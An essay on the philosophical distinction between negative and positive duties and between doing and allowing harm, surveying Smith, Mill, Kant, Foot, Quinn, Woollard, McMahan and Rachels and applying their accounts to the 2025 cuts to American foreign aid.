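# Negative and Positive Duties, and Why Restraint Is Held to Be Cheaper Than Aid

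## Negative duties, positive duties and the claims made about them

Adam Smith remarked in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people can often keep every rule of justice "by sitting still and doing nothing". According to the Fraser Institute's *Justice and beneficence* (2022), these rules protect a neighbour's life and person, their property, and what others have promised them. Smith called justice a negative virtue because it mostly consists in not injuring anyone. Its counterpart, beneficence, means improving someone's situation and, on Smith's account, requires giving up money, time or other resources.

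Many moral traditions distinguish leaving people alone from helping them, and contain the idea that leaving them alone is easier. Philosophers now mostly discuss this distinction in terms of duties. A negative duty is a duty not to do something to someone, such as killing her, injuring her or taking what is hers. A positive duty is a duty to do or provide something for someone, such as rescuing or feeding her. Saying that negative duties are easier to fulfil can mean several things, all of them different from saying that a breach of a negative duty is harder to justify.

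### Duties, rights and liberties

A man has a negative duty not to steal groceries from his neighbour, an old woman. If she lives alone and is too ill to go out, he may also have a positive duty to bring her some.

Calling these duties means more than that it would be good of him to comply. John Stuart Mill (1861), in *Utilitarianism*, wrote that a duty can be "exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt". For Mill the penalty may come from the law, other people's opinion or the wrongdoer's own conscience. Where nobody would deserve even a bad conscience for not doing something, the act is admirable but optional. Smith set stricter limits on force among equals. He thought that friends, for example, have duties of beneficence to one another, but that private people may not compel each other to perform them, partly because a man who fails to help leaves the other person no worse off than she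 was. The rest of the street could shun the man who let the old woman go hungry but, on Smith's view, could not fine him. Smith made an exception for the lawgiver, who may command people to help one another to a certain degree, though he warned that pushing this too far destroys liberty.

Many duties come paired with a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses the vocabulary of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, in which A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages corresponds to her employer's duty to pay them, and a child's claim against abuse corresponds to everyone else's duty not to abuse the child. A negative right is a claim to non-interference, and a positive right is a claim to some good or service. The old woman has a negative right that the man and everyone else leave her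 groceries alone. She may also have a positive right to be fed, but it is much less obvious who has the duty to feed her.

The wording of a duty does not reliably show whether it is negative or positive. "Do not let her starve" is phrased as a prohibition, but it is a positive duty because it can require giving her food. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify some acts, such as cancelling a regular payment that was keeping someone fed. The classification depends on whether the act does harm or merely allows it.

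Negative and positive duties are distinct from negative and positive liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous in a 1958 lecture. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, and positive liberty is being one's own master. Both are conditions a person can be in, whereas a duty is a requirement on someone's conduct, and neither kind of duty always corresponds to the liberty of the same name. A man who stays out of an old woman's house respects her negative liberty by carrying out a negative duty, but a police officer who stops a burglar there protects the same liberty by carrying out a positive duty. Bringing her groceries can also fulfil a positive duty without making her her own master.

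### Perfect and imperfect duties

Philosophers also divide duties into perfect and imperfect ones. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties*, Immanuel Kant's mature view was that perfect duties require people to perform or omit particular acts. His examples include keeping promises and repaying debts. Imperfect duties require people to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leave them latitude about where, when and how to serve it. Mill thought the names were poorly chosen and preferred the jurists' definition, under which a duty is perfect if someone has a corresponding right and imperfect otherwise. Beneficence is imperfect on this definition because people must practise it, but "not towards any definite person, nor at any prescribed time".

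People understandably equate perfect duties with negative ones and imperfect duties with positive ones. Guyer (1998), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, describes Kant's perfect duties as prohibiting specific kinds of action and his imperfect duties as prescribing general ends. This fits the standard examples, since the duty not to steal is negative and perfect, while the duty of charity is positive and imperfect.

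But if the man has promised to bring the old woman groceries on Friday, his duty is positive, because he cannot fulfil it by staying at home. It is also perfect, because she has a right to a particular thing on a particular day. Duties to repay debts and pay wages are also positive and perfect. Duties of restraint can leave latitude, as when a duty to drive less lets the driver decide which journeys to give up. Samuel Kahn, in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests*, calls the positive/negative distinction "orthogonal" to the perfect/imperfect one, though he applies it to maxims (the principles on which people act) and not directly to acts.

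The promise also explains why Smith needed the word "often", since a man who has promised groceries, or who owes money, breaks a rule of justice by sitting still. Some of the clarity attributed to negative duties may belong instead to perfect duties, because the man knows exactly what he has to do on Friday and many prohibitions are less definite than that.

### Three claims about ease and one about stringency

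Moral theories differ on whether negative duties have special standing. Consequentialism is the view that only the value of an act's outcomes makes it right or wrong, so doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. In rival theories, often called deontological, other things matter too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, almost all their defenders think doing harm is worse.

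A consequentialist can still put prohibitions first for practical reasons, as Mill did. He argued that rules against hurting people matter more to human well-being than any others, since a person may not need other people's help but always needs them not to harm him. He accepted that these rules therefore have exceptions, and that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine when that is necessary to save a life.

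The idea that restraint is easier than help consists of three claims, which are largely about what duties involve in practice. Consequentialists and their opponents can therefore agree on much of it.

One claim is that refraining demands less of the agent than helping. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, states the usual view before attacking it. Not harming people seems "straightforward and easy", because one simply does not kill, rape, attack or rob them. The man keeps his duty about the groceries even while he is asleep, whereas shopping for the old woman takes an afternoon and some money. This claim concerns the demands on him, not what the public pays to enforce the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights observes that a legal system that protects citizens from assault may need more money than a welfare system. That is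 a good reply to anyone who thinks negative rights are cheap for the state, but it does not affect the claim about what duties demand of the agent.

Negative duties are also said to be more determinate than positive ones, meaning that they specify more fully who must do what, for whom and how much. The duty not to steal seems plain, since nobody may steal anything from anyone. The duty to help is less clear, because the old woman might need food, money, a doctor or company. Smith likened the rules of justice to those of grammar, but thought that helping well takes detailed knowledge of both the giver and the receiver. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed the question of who must act. Without institutions such as a health service, a right to health care does not specify who must provide it, whereas a right against assault binds everyone.

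The remaining claim about ease is that people can keep all their duties to refrain at once. This is joint satisfiability, which philosophers of rights call compossibility. In one evening, the man can refrain from robbing any house in the city, but he cannot shop for every sick person in it. The economist David Friedman makes the point about rights in Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010). He argues that people can mostly defend their negative rights with only a small risk of making inconsistent claims, while positive rights are "open-ended claims against the world" and so almost bound to conflict. His argument still allows for occasional conflicts between negative rights.

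One of these claims can be true of a duty when another is not. For example, a duty to give a tenth of one's income to a named charity would be fully determinate but, for most people, expensive.

Many philosophers hold that negative duties are more stringent than positive ones, meaning that it takes more to justify breaching them. A duty's stringency is separate from how wrong it is to breach it without justification. The philosopher Warren Quinn pointed out that the police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, the worse wrong.

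The legal philosopher Michael Moore used two cases to argue that negative duties are more stringent than positive ones. One may stop saving one baby in order to save two others, but one may not pull away the rope keeping a baby alive in order to save two. Kamm (1994), in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, agrees that negative duties are more stringent but doubts that these cases show it. Someone who turns from one baby to two may be fulfilling the duty to aid as many as possible, in which case nothing has overridden that duty. Kamm prefers a case about a driver. The duty not to kill may require the driver to take a very dangerous road because the car would run somebody over on the easy one. If the dangerous road is instead the only way to reach a dying person, the danger may excuse the driver from going.

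Kamm's driver has a negative duty that is both demanding and strong. Other duties are undemanding and weak. The man next door gives up nothing by keeping off the old woman's lawn, and almost any reason, such as a shout from inside her house, would justify crossing it. A positive duty can be undemanding and strong. Throwing a life preserver to a drowning person takes a moment, and hardly anything would excuse not throwing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing uses the life preserver to show that the greater ease of not killing is "only a tendency". It also gives an example in which not killing is hard: someone whose car has lost its brakes has to hold tight to a tree to stop the car from running into a pedestrian.

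How much a duty demands of someone therefore doesn't show how strict it is, though in practice people reason much as if it did. Lichtenberg argues that the complaint that duties of aid demand too much is persuasive partly because duties not to harm seem strict yet easy to keep. If refraining from harm turns out to be demanding, people who accepted strict prohibitions because they seemed easy to keep have to decide whether to accept the burden or relax the prohibitions.

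### What each claim would need in order to hold of any agent

The examples so far involve people who have ordinary wants, have a limited ability to affect others, and agree on who owns what. Extending the same claims to agents in general, including artificial ones, requires stating premises that neighbours can take for granted.

The cost claim holds only if the agent can pursue its aims without breaching a negative duty, and if doing so means giving up less than it would by helping. A well-fed man loses nothing by leaving the groceries alone, but a starving man with no other food does. If an agent wants above all something that other people already have, restraint means giving up whatever that thing is worth to it, while an agent that likes helping may lose nothing by giving aid. The cost claim therefore depends on the agent's aims and surroundings, so it cannot follow from the definition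 of a negative duty. Even for humans, Smith's phrase is not quite literal, since a person who really did sit still would starve, but most people can choose among many ways of living that injure nobody.

Determinacy requires a baseline for judging whether someone has suffered interference or has merely gone without help. The agent also has to be able to recognise that baseline without the upbringing that teaches people about property and consent. An agent can, however, comply without understanding anything about the duty. Kahn notes that an agent can avoid violating a negative duty "unthinkingly". Somebody living in 300 BCE had no concept of a Nazi, could not have adopted the principle of helping the Nazis, and so did not breach the duty against adopting it. But this works only where the agent is unable to do the forbidden thing, so the more an agent can affect, the less it can rely on complying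 this way.

Each negative duty rules out some of the options open to an agent at a given moment, and the agent can keep all its negative duties if at least one option remains. If doing nothing is always an option and no negative duty rules it out, then adding more prohibitions can never produce a conflict, because doing nothing satisfies them all. A positive duty requires the agent to choose from some group of options, so the agent can keep all its positive duties only if those groups have an option in common. An agent with a duty to make one delivery and a duty to make another at the same hour in a different town has no such option.

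So a guarantee can cover every agent only if the null action, or some other option, is always innocent. The null action is not innocent for the driver holding on to the tree, because his car hits the pedestrian if he does nothing. An agent that has already set many things in motion could often be in his position.

Whether negative duties would be stricter than positive duties for any agent depends on why they are stricter. Kamm's explanation is that the victim has a stronger claim to what she has independently of the agent than to what she could get only through the agent's help. If Kamm is right, the agent's nature and wants do not affect which duty is stricter. Mill's explanation is partly that rules against harm keep the peace among equals who would otherwise see one another as probable enemies, and that everyone has an interest in teaching others those rules. An agent that nobody could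 hurt would not share that interest, and Mill's case for holding it to the same rules would have to rest on the well-being of the people it could hurt.

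## Where doing harm ends and allowing it begins

A negative duty forbids doing harm, so people can tell whether they are keeping it only if they know which conduct counts as doing harm. Quinn described a man who regularly refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace to keep it burning. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, agrees with Quinn that the man allowed the death but did not kill anyone. If so, he kept his negative duties even though he stayed away. If staying away had counted as killing, his negative duty would have required him to tend the furnace every day, and restraint would have demanded as much of him as helping.

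*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015) presents three cases from Woollard's 2015 book that an analysis of the distinction has to explain. A car with someone inside stands at the top of a slope that ends in a cliff. If a passer-by pushes the car and it goes over, he has done harm. If the car is already rolling and he could stop it by moving a rock into its path but doesn't, he has allowed harm. Hardly anyone disputes those two verdicts, but people disagree about the third case, in which the passer-by removes a rock already lying in the car's path.

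### Distinctions that usually coincide with it

Whether someone does harm or allows it doesn't depend on intention, though doing harm is often intentional and allowing it often isn't. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed him, and a relative may deliberately let a child drown to inherit his fortune. The distinction also doesn't depend on how easily the harm could be avoided, as the life preserver and the car without brakes showed, or on how certain the harm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing gives the example of a poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of not working. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed her. If the only person able to water a plant doesn't, its death is certain, but that person has only allowed it.

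Causation also does not distinguish doing harm from allowing it, at least on most current theories of causation. On those theories, when a houseplant dies because its owner failed to water it, that failure is a cause of its death.

Doing harm can't be defined as the morally worse kind of conduct, because parents who don't feed their children allow them to die, which is appalling, while killing in self-defence can be acceptable. But the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that people's moral judgement of a behaviour influences whether they class it as doing or allowing. Someone who calls a policy "killing" may therefore be expressing a condemnation they had already reached on other grounds.

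The distinction between action and inaction is the hardest to keep separate from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose 1967 article began the modern debate, pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled, although all he did was stay away. Jonathan Bennett gave an example of the reverse, in which a donor acts, by telephoning an attorney to cancel a direct debit, but only lets a starving child die. Not everybody accepts these descriptions. But if Foot is right about the actor, someone can do harm by doing nothing, even if they have set nothing dangerous in motion.

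### What would have happened without the agent

Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, considered a test on which an agent has done harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm on this test, but a bystander who doesn't rescue a drowning swimmer does not, because the swimmer would have drowned even if the bystander had never been born.

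Kagan also showed how the test gives the wrong answer. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. By this test, the new king killed his brother, though he only refused to feed him.

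One repair is to imagine the agent absent from the scene instead of never having existed. Frances Howard-Snyder objected to this version with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died even if Franz had been absent, so the repaired test implies that Franz merely allowed the death.

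Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened in the course of nature, for instance because he was asleep. Bennett replied with the example of a man whose muscular spasm will jerk his hand onto an alarm button unless he controls it. If he controls it, Donagan's test makes him responsible for keeping the alarm silent, but he seems only to have refrained from setting it off. Kagan considered a further refinement, which asks whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had reacted differently. This removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because everyone who could have rescued a drowning swimmer would count as having drowned him.

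Woollard traces much of this trouble to the tests' shared assumption that an agent who does or allows harm must make a difference to whether it occurs. Franz makes no difference to whether his victim dies, yet he is plainly a killer. If Woollard is right, an analysis must consider how the harm actually came about as well as what would have happened otherwise.

### Foot's sequences and Quinn's direct contributions

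Foot's analysis does this. She thought of a harm as the result of a sequence of events and distinguished four ways in which an agent can be related to that sequence:

- initiating it, as when someone pushes the car;
- sustaining it, which means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, as when someone pushes the car again after it has slowed down;
- enabling it, which means removing something that would have stopped it, such as the rock;
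- forbearing to prevent it, as when someone leaves the rock lying beside the road.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and enabling it or forbearing to prevent it as allowing harm. Franz initiates such a sequence whether or not Hans is waiting, so Foot's analysis correctly counts him as doing harm.

Quinn's furnace case was an objection to Foot, who seemed to say that an agent allows harm only when a threatening sequence is already under way. But it is odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the helper left. Woollard answers that the sequence must be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour but need not have begun. A driver who knows that a boulder will crush a trapped man and passes without helping merely allows his death, whether the boulder is already rolling or won't fall for hours. This leaves "independent" undefined.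 It can't mean causally independent, because in ordinary cases of allowing harm the victim would have been saved if the agent had acted differently. Foot also gave no rule for telling enabling, which is a way of allowing harm, from sustaining, which is a way of doing it.

Quinn proposed that an agent does harm when his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when his most direct contribution is an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps explain the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital and passes a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a boulder. Driving on is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only by explaining why the rescuer did not free him. Not freeing him is the more direct contribution, so the rescuer allows the death. If instead the boulder is blocking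 the road and the rescuer pushes it towards Charlie, the push is the most direct contribution, and the rescuer kills him.

Quinn made one exception. A passenger on a train sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants it to take him to save some drowning people. Quinn thought that this passenger kills, because the train is acting as his agent. If he had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would not have killed. So on Quinn's view, whether someone does harm or allows it can depend partly on what he intends.

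A more basic difficulty is that Quinn did not explain what makes something an action. Pushing a boulder is clearly an action, but Bennett asked why it isn't a failure to perform the action of leaving the boulder where it is.

### Counting the alternatives

Bennett drew the line by counting the ways the agent could have behaved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, the agent's behaviour is positively relevant to it, which is roughly what people mean by doing. If most of them would have led to the harm, the behaviour is negatively relevant, which is roughly allowing. Pouring salt on a slug counts as doing harm because most of the other things the person could have done would have left it alive. Leaving a slug in the path of a car counts as allowing harm because nearly all of the other things the person could have done would also have left it in the road.

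Counting harmless alternatives makes Bennett's distinction exact without relying on a prior idea of action. It also makes the distinction look morally trivial, since it is hard to see why their number should matter in itself. Bennett accepted this, and he explained the distinction's appeal by how easily people can usually avoid doing harm.

Bennett's count of the things a person could do seems to get two of Quinn's cases backwards. In the first, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement will disturb the dust. In the second, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry makes any movement at all. Most of the things Henry could do in the dust case would save Bill, so by Bennett's count he is positively relevant to Bill's death if he keeps still. Most of the things he could do in the detector case would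 kill Bill, so he is only negatively relevant if he waves an arm. Quinn added that Henry may apparently keep still in the dust case if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not set off the detector to save five.

Bennett had a good reply to philosophers who conclude that nobody can do harm by keeping still. If someone finds himself sitting on a patient's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves, he does seem to do harm by staying put. Bennett suggested that people associate stillness with allowing because keeping still is very rarely the only way to bring about a particular result. That may explain why people reach Quinn's verdicts so readily, but it doesn't show that those verdicts are mistaken.

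Howard-Snyder's objection to Bennett has the same structure as the case of Franz. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor dead. Nearly everything else Sassan could have done would also have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's count he is only negatively relevant to it. Bennett suggested that the result to consider is Victor's death at that exact moment, because Baxter would have fired slightly later. Howard-Snyder replied that one can give Baxter a faster gun, so that Victor dies at the same moment either way.

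The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* give a better repair, which they credit to Woollard. It applies the count to the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour rather than to the death. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would not have involved pulling the trigger, so his relevance is positive after all. This version counts alternatives to classify the behaviour that contributed to the harm, and it needs another account to identify that behaviour.

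### Substantial facts

In her book, Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and tries to distinguish what belongs to a sequence from what is merely a condition for it. On her account, as Blair sets it out, facts about what is the case are substantial, meaning suitable to form part of a sequence, while facts about what is not the case are normally insubstantial. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from his behaviour to the harm.

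When the passer-by pushes the car, every link in the chain from the push to the car's rolling down the slope and over the cliff is a positive fact. When he fails to put the rock in place, the chain consists of his failure to act and the absence of the rock. When he takes the rock away, his act is a positive fact, but it contributes to the death only through the absence of the rock. Woollard therefore classes removing the rock as allowing harm.

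She adds two qualifications. First, a negative fact is substantial if it contradicts what people normally presuppose. Audiences presuppose that actors turn up, so an actor's absence can be part of a harmful sequence. People presuppose that a room contains oxygen, so somebody who removes it while wearing a mask kills the other occupant. Second, the absence of a barrier counts as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, if its owner had authorised its use to protect her, or if she had a claim to it that did not rest on her need. If the person in the car had put her own rock on the slope as a precaution, the passer-by who moves it does her harm.

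Blair's most persuasive objection to Woollard's account concerns presuppositions. Some bombs suffocate people by consuming the oxygen around them. In a war zone where such bombs had fallen for years, the lack of oxygen would surprise nobody, so the account seems to imply that the bomber merely allows the deaths. But the bomber still kills people, even if everyone has grown used to it.

He also describes a push that sends a car down a slope and starts a landslide, which washes away a rock that would have stopped the car. The car's fall depends on the absence of a rock, yet the person who pushed it has clearly killed someone. According to Blair, Woollard replies that the death would still have depended on the push even if somebody else had moved the rock. Blair answers that this does not fit an ordinary stabbing. A stab wound kills by stopping the flow of blood, which is an absence, and if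 that absence had not depended on the stabbing, the death would not have depended on the stabbing either.

The qualification about ownership has held up better than the one about surprise. Its drawback is that whether the passer-by does harm now depends on who owns the rock, which he cannot tell from looking at the slope without knowing the local property rules.

### When someone removes a barrier

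In many real disputes, someone removes a protection without touching the person it protected. An action/inaction test counts every such case as doing harm, because the agent acted. Quinn's view seems to imply the same, although he said it might need amendments, which he did not specify, to handle the withdrawal of aid. Foot, as most readers interpret her, counts every such case as enabling harm, and therefore as allowing it. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that neither classification can be right for all of these cases.

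McMahan's main example is a safety net. A person leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a free-standing net underneath. If the person's enemy whisks the net away, he kills the person. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people falling from another building, he seems only to have let the first person die. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, but a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die. McMahan also uses a version of Bennett's cancelled payment. A man learns that, because of a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save the lives of people in a remote village. He telephones to stop the transfer, and the villagers die. Stopping the transfer looks much like never having given the money.

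McMahan explains these verdicts by asking who provided the barrier, whether it needs more from the provider to keep working, and whether it is already operating. Removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it and it either needs more from them or is not yet operating. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

| Case | Did the remover provide the barrier? | Does it sustain itself? | Is it already operating? | Result |
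|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter moves his net | Yes | Yes | No | Allowing |
| Enemy moves the firefighter's net | No | Yes | No | Doing |
| Doctor switches off a respirator | Yes, on the hospital's behalf | No | Yes | Allowing |
| Enemy switches off a respirator | No | No | Yes | Doing |
| Donor stops the bank transfer | Yes | No, it uses the donor's income | No | Allowing |
| Executioner opens his own trapdoor | Yes | Arguably not | Yes | Allowing |

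One case that poses a problem for McMahan involves a trapdoor. An innocent man stands on it with a noose around his neck, and whoever pulls the lever plainly kills him. But if the executioner owns the trapdoor, the man's safety depends on the continued use of the executioner's property, much as a patient's safety depends on the hospital's machine.

Samuel Rickless holds that removing a barrier is always allowing harm, but he treats the executioner differently because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved. The executioner therefore starts a new harmful sequence. Rickless thinks the enemy with the net seems like a killer only because of his malice. Woollard tests this with two people who share a decent motive. Each takes a net from under a falling stranger to save his wife from a nearby fire, but one takes his own net and the other takes the stranger's. Woollard still sees the first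 as allowing harm and the second as doing it, which suggests that ownership matters here and not malice alone.

Woollard concedes that many people would call it "murder" if a man pulled his own net away merely to protect its expensive frame from the heat, but not if he had refused to put it there. She concludes that the difference between action and inaction has some moral importance of its own, alongside the difference between doing and allowing.

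Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category for such cases, in which the agent did something relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects the action to it. On their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. With Matthew Lindauer, they carried out studies which, they argue, show that people ordinarily treat the removal of barriers as a separate category. Such studies are evidence about common-sense morality, which might be mistaken.

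Timothy Hall also defends a third category, but thinks the moral status of these cases depends largely on who has a right to the resource. This view fits the two net cases better than a fixed intermediate status does, because taking the stranger's net seems about as bad as pushing him, while taking back one's own may be permissible. If Hall is right, we have to settle who was entitled to a protection before we can say how serious it is to withdraw it.

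### The 2025 cuts to American aid

In January 2025 President Trump suspended all US foreign assistance pending a review. A few weeks later, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), the administration announced it would end more than 90% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. Elon Musk, then head of the Department of Government Efficiency, had pushed to close the agency.

In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimated the resulting deaths by multiplying the fall in spending by the number of lives each dollar had been saving. Compared with 2024, global health spending fell by $3.1 billion, which implies about 900,000 deaths in a year at an average of one life saved per $3,457. Humanitarian spending fell by $1.9 billion, which implies about 109,000 more at one life saved per $17,837.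 The total is about one million, or about 510,000 when compared with 2023. Commitments to future spending fell further, implying between 670,000 and 1.6 million deaths a year if they did not recover.

These figures are forecasts based on budgets, not counts of deaths. They assume that the cuts fell on programmes of average effectiveness, although officials gave some priority to life-saving aid. They also leave out other governments' responses. Nigeria, for example, added $200 million to its health budget after losing perhaps $500 million in American health aid.

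Later evidence is mixed. In March, *Sustaining HIV/AIDS treatment efforts in wake of cuts* (Roeder, 2026) reported that fewer people had dropped out of HIV treatment than experts had predicted. A study of Zambia published in November, *Mortality Effects of the 2025 US Aid Freeze* (Figueiredo Walter, Karlan and colleagues, 2026), found a 26% increase in deaths among people living with HIV, according to *Musk is running from what he did to the world's poorest kids* (Stoehr, 2026). The size of the toll is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

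If the agent is the United States, withdrawing the money fairly clearly counts as allowing harm under McMahan's tests. The United States provided the aid, and HIV treatment, even when already operating, is not self-sustaining, because patients need more drugs and someone has to keep paying for them. The result changes if the officials who made the cuts were not acting for the United States. Congress traditionally controls federal spending, and an official who stopped payments without authority would resemble a stranger moving the firefighter's net. The classification therefore depends partly on American constitutional law.

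The estimated deaths also differ in kind. Cancelling awards that supported about 2.3 million people on HIV drugs removed a barrier to harm. But Kenny and Sandefur found that a lack of new awards was increasingly the main reason spending fell. Between 21 January and the end of the fiscal year, the government's disaster account made only one new relief award of more than $2 million. Failing to respond to a new famine is an ordinary case of allowing harm on almost any analysis. On Barry and Øverland's view, then, the cuts enabled some of the deaths and merely allowed others, and the budget figures do not show how many there were of each.

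For the cancelled awards, Foot's account, as usually read, leads to the same answer as McMahan's tests. Under Quinn's unamended account, the cancellations count as doing harm because the most direct contribution to the harm was an order to stop. Oddly, restraint would then cost nothing for a government that had never paid for anyone's HIV drugs, but a government that had started paying could fulfil this negative duty only by continuing to pay or by making sure that somebody else took over.

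Commentators have described the cuts in all of these ways. Bill Gates accused Musk of "killing the world's poorest children" (Fortune, 2025). In *USAID cuts*, the bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer (2025) treated the cuts as a failure to give what is owed, and condemned them alongside the aid cuts of Britain, France and Germany and the inadequate giving of other rich countries. Human Rights Watch compared them to a hospital administrator having all the machines unplugged to save electricity and reviewing their purpose afterwards. By McMahan's tests, even that administrator might only be allowing the patients to die, since the hospital provided the machines and has to keep powering them. If so, allowing harm can be about as bad as anything an administrator could do.

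The most explicit attempt to apply the distinction is a blog post, *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness*, which concludes that Musk's conduct was probably more like killing than like failing to save. It argues that he interfered, perhaps unlawfully, with aid that was not his own, and McMahan's first test supports this. It also argues that many more people would be alive if Musk had never existed. The post acknowledges that this test is imperfect. Kagan's king illustrates the problem, since the younger brother would also have lived if the man who refused him food had never existed. The test also gives different answers for Musk and for the United States, because without the United States the patients would not have had American aid to lose.

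## Why harming might be harder to justify than not helping

If killing is no harder to justify than letting die, it makes no moral difference whether the cuts to American aid killed people or let them die. Most people assume killing is harder to justify. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes Philippa Foot's observation that people think it worse to murder someone to get money for a nice winter coat than to keep back money they were about to send to Oxfam. Woollard argues that without this assumption, morality would become either far more permissive, allowing people to kill to protect their own projects, or far more demanding, requiring them to make constant sacrifices to save others.

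### The bathtub cases

The philosopher James Rachels thought it was a mistake to assume that harming is harder to justify than not helping. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), he argued against the American Medical Association, which let doctors stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but condemned mercy killing. He described two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the child. Jones sneaks in to do the same, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

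Rachels designed the cases to be exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die. If that difference mattered in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith. Rachels thinks he did not, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only stood there. He concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that when a particular killing is worse, the reason is something else, such as the killer's motive. He suggests that people believe otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting out of mercy.

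Rachels also described how acting on the distinction can cause harm. A patient dying in agony from throat cancer may suffer longer if his doctors withdraw treatment than if they give him a lethal injection. Some parents and doctors at the time refused a simple operation to clear a blocked intestine in babies with Down's syndrome, and the babies died of dehydration and infection over several days. Babies with Down's syndrome who had no blockage lived, because nobody was prepared to kill them. Rachels argued that, whatever one thought of the value of these lives, it was absurd for a baby's survival to depend on the state of its intestine.

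James Rachels's bathtub argument moves from a single pair of cases to killing and letting die in general. Although Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, he objected in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that this move assumes moral factors add up, with each contributing the same amount wherever it appears. Many things are not additive in this way. Campbell Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant players who don't work together. If moral factors interact in a similar way, whether an act is a killing could matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another.

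Kagan also pointed out that the same method gives contradictory results. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard gives the example of a mountain rescuer who may drive past Charlie to get two injured men to hospital but may not push a boulder onto him for the same purpose. These cases also seem to differ only in whether the rescuer does harm or allows it, yet here the difference seems enormous. Richard Trammell suggested why the difference might be hard to detect in the bathroom, using the analogy that two different wines can taste the same when both are mixed with green persimmon juice.

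Quinn's reply is the most damaging to Rachels, because it grants that Smith and Jones are equally wicked. As his example of the police break-in showed, how much justification an act needs is separate from how bad the act is without any. Blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so we cannot tell from their cases whether one of them would have needed more. The difference between harming and not helping reappears when the agent has a good reason, such as saving the rescuer's two patients.

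Two other philosophers challenge what Rachels says about the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She claims that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill objects that the cases differ in another way, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, whereas Smith could not merely let his cousin die. He adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But the third man may seem worse only because of his motives, since killing a child who was about to die anyway suggests that he likes killing.

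Opponents of the distinction often cite a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think he may turn it, although he would be killing one person to avoid letting five die. Derek Parfit concluded that it makes no difference whom a threat was originally heading towards. Kamm replied with a version that has five people on each track. If harming needed no more justification than not helping, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley, but he clearly must not. So if he may turn it onto one person in the original case, the greater number of lives saved must outweigh a real objection to killing.

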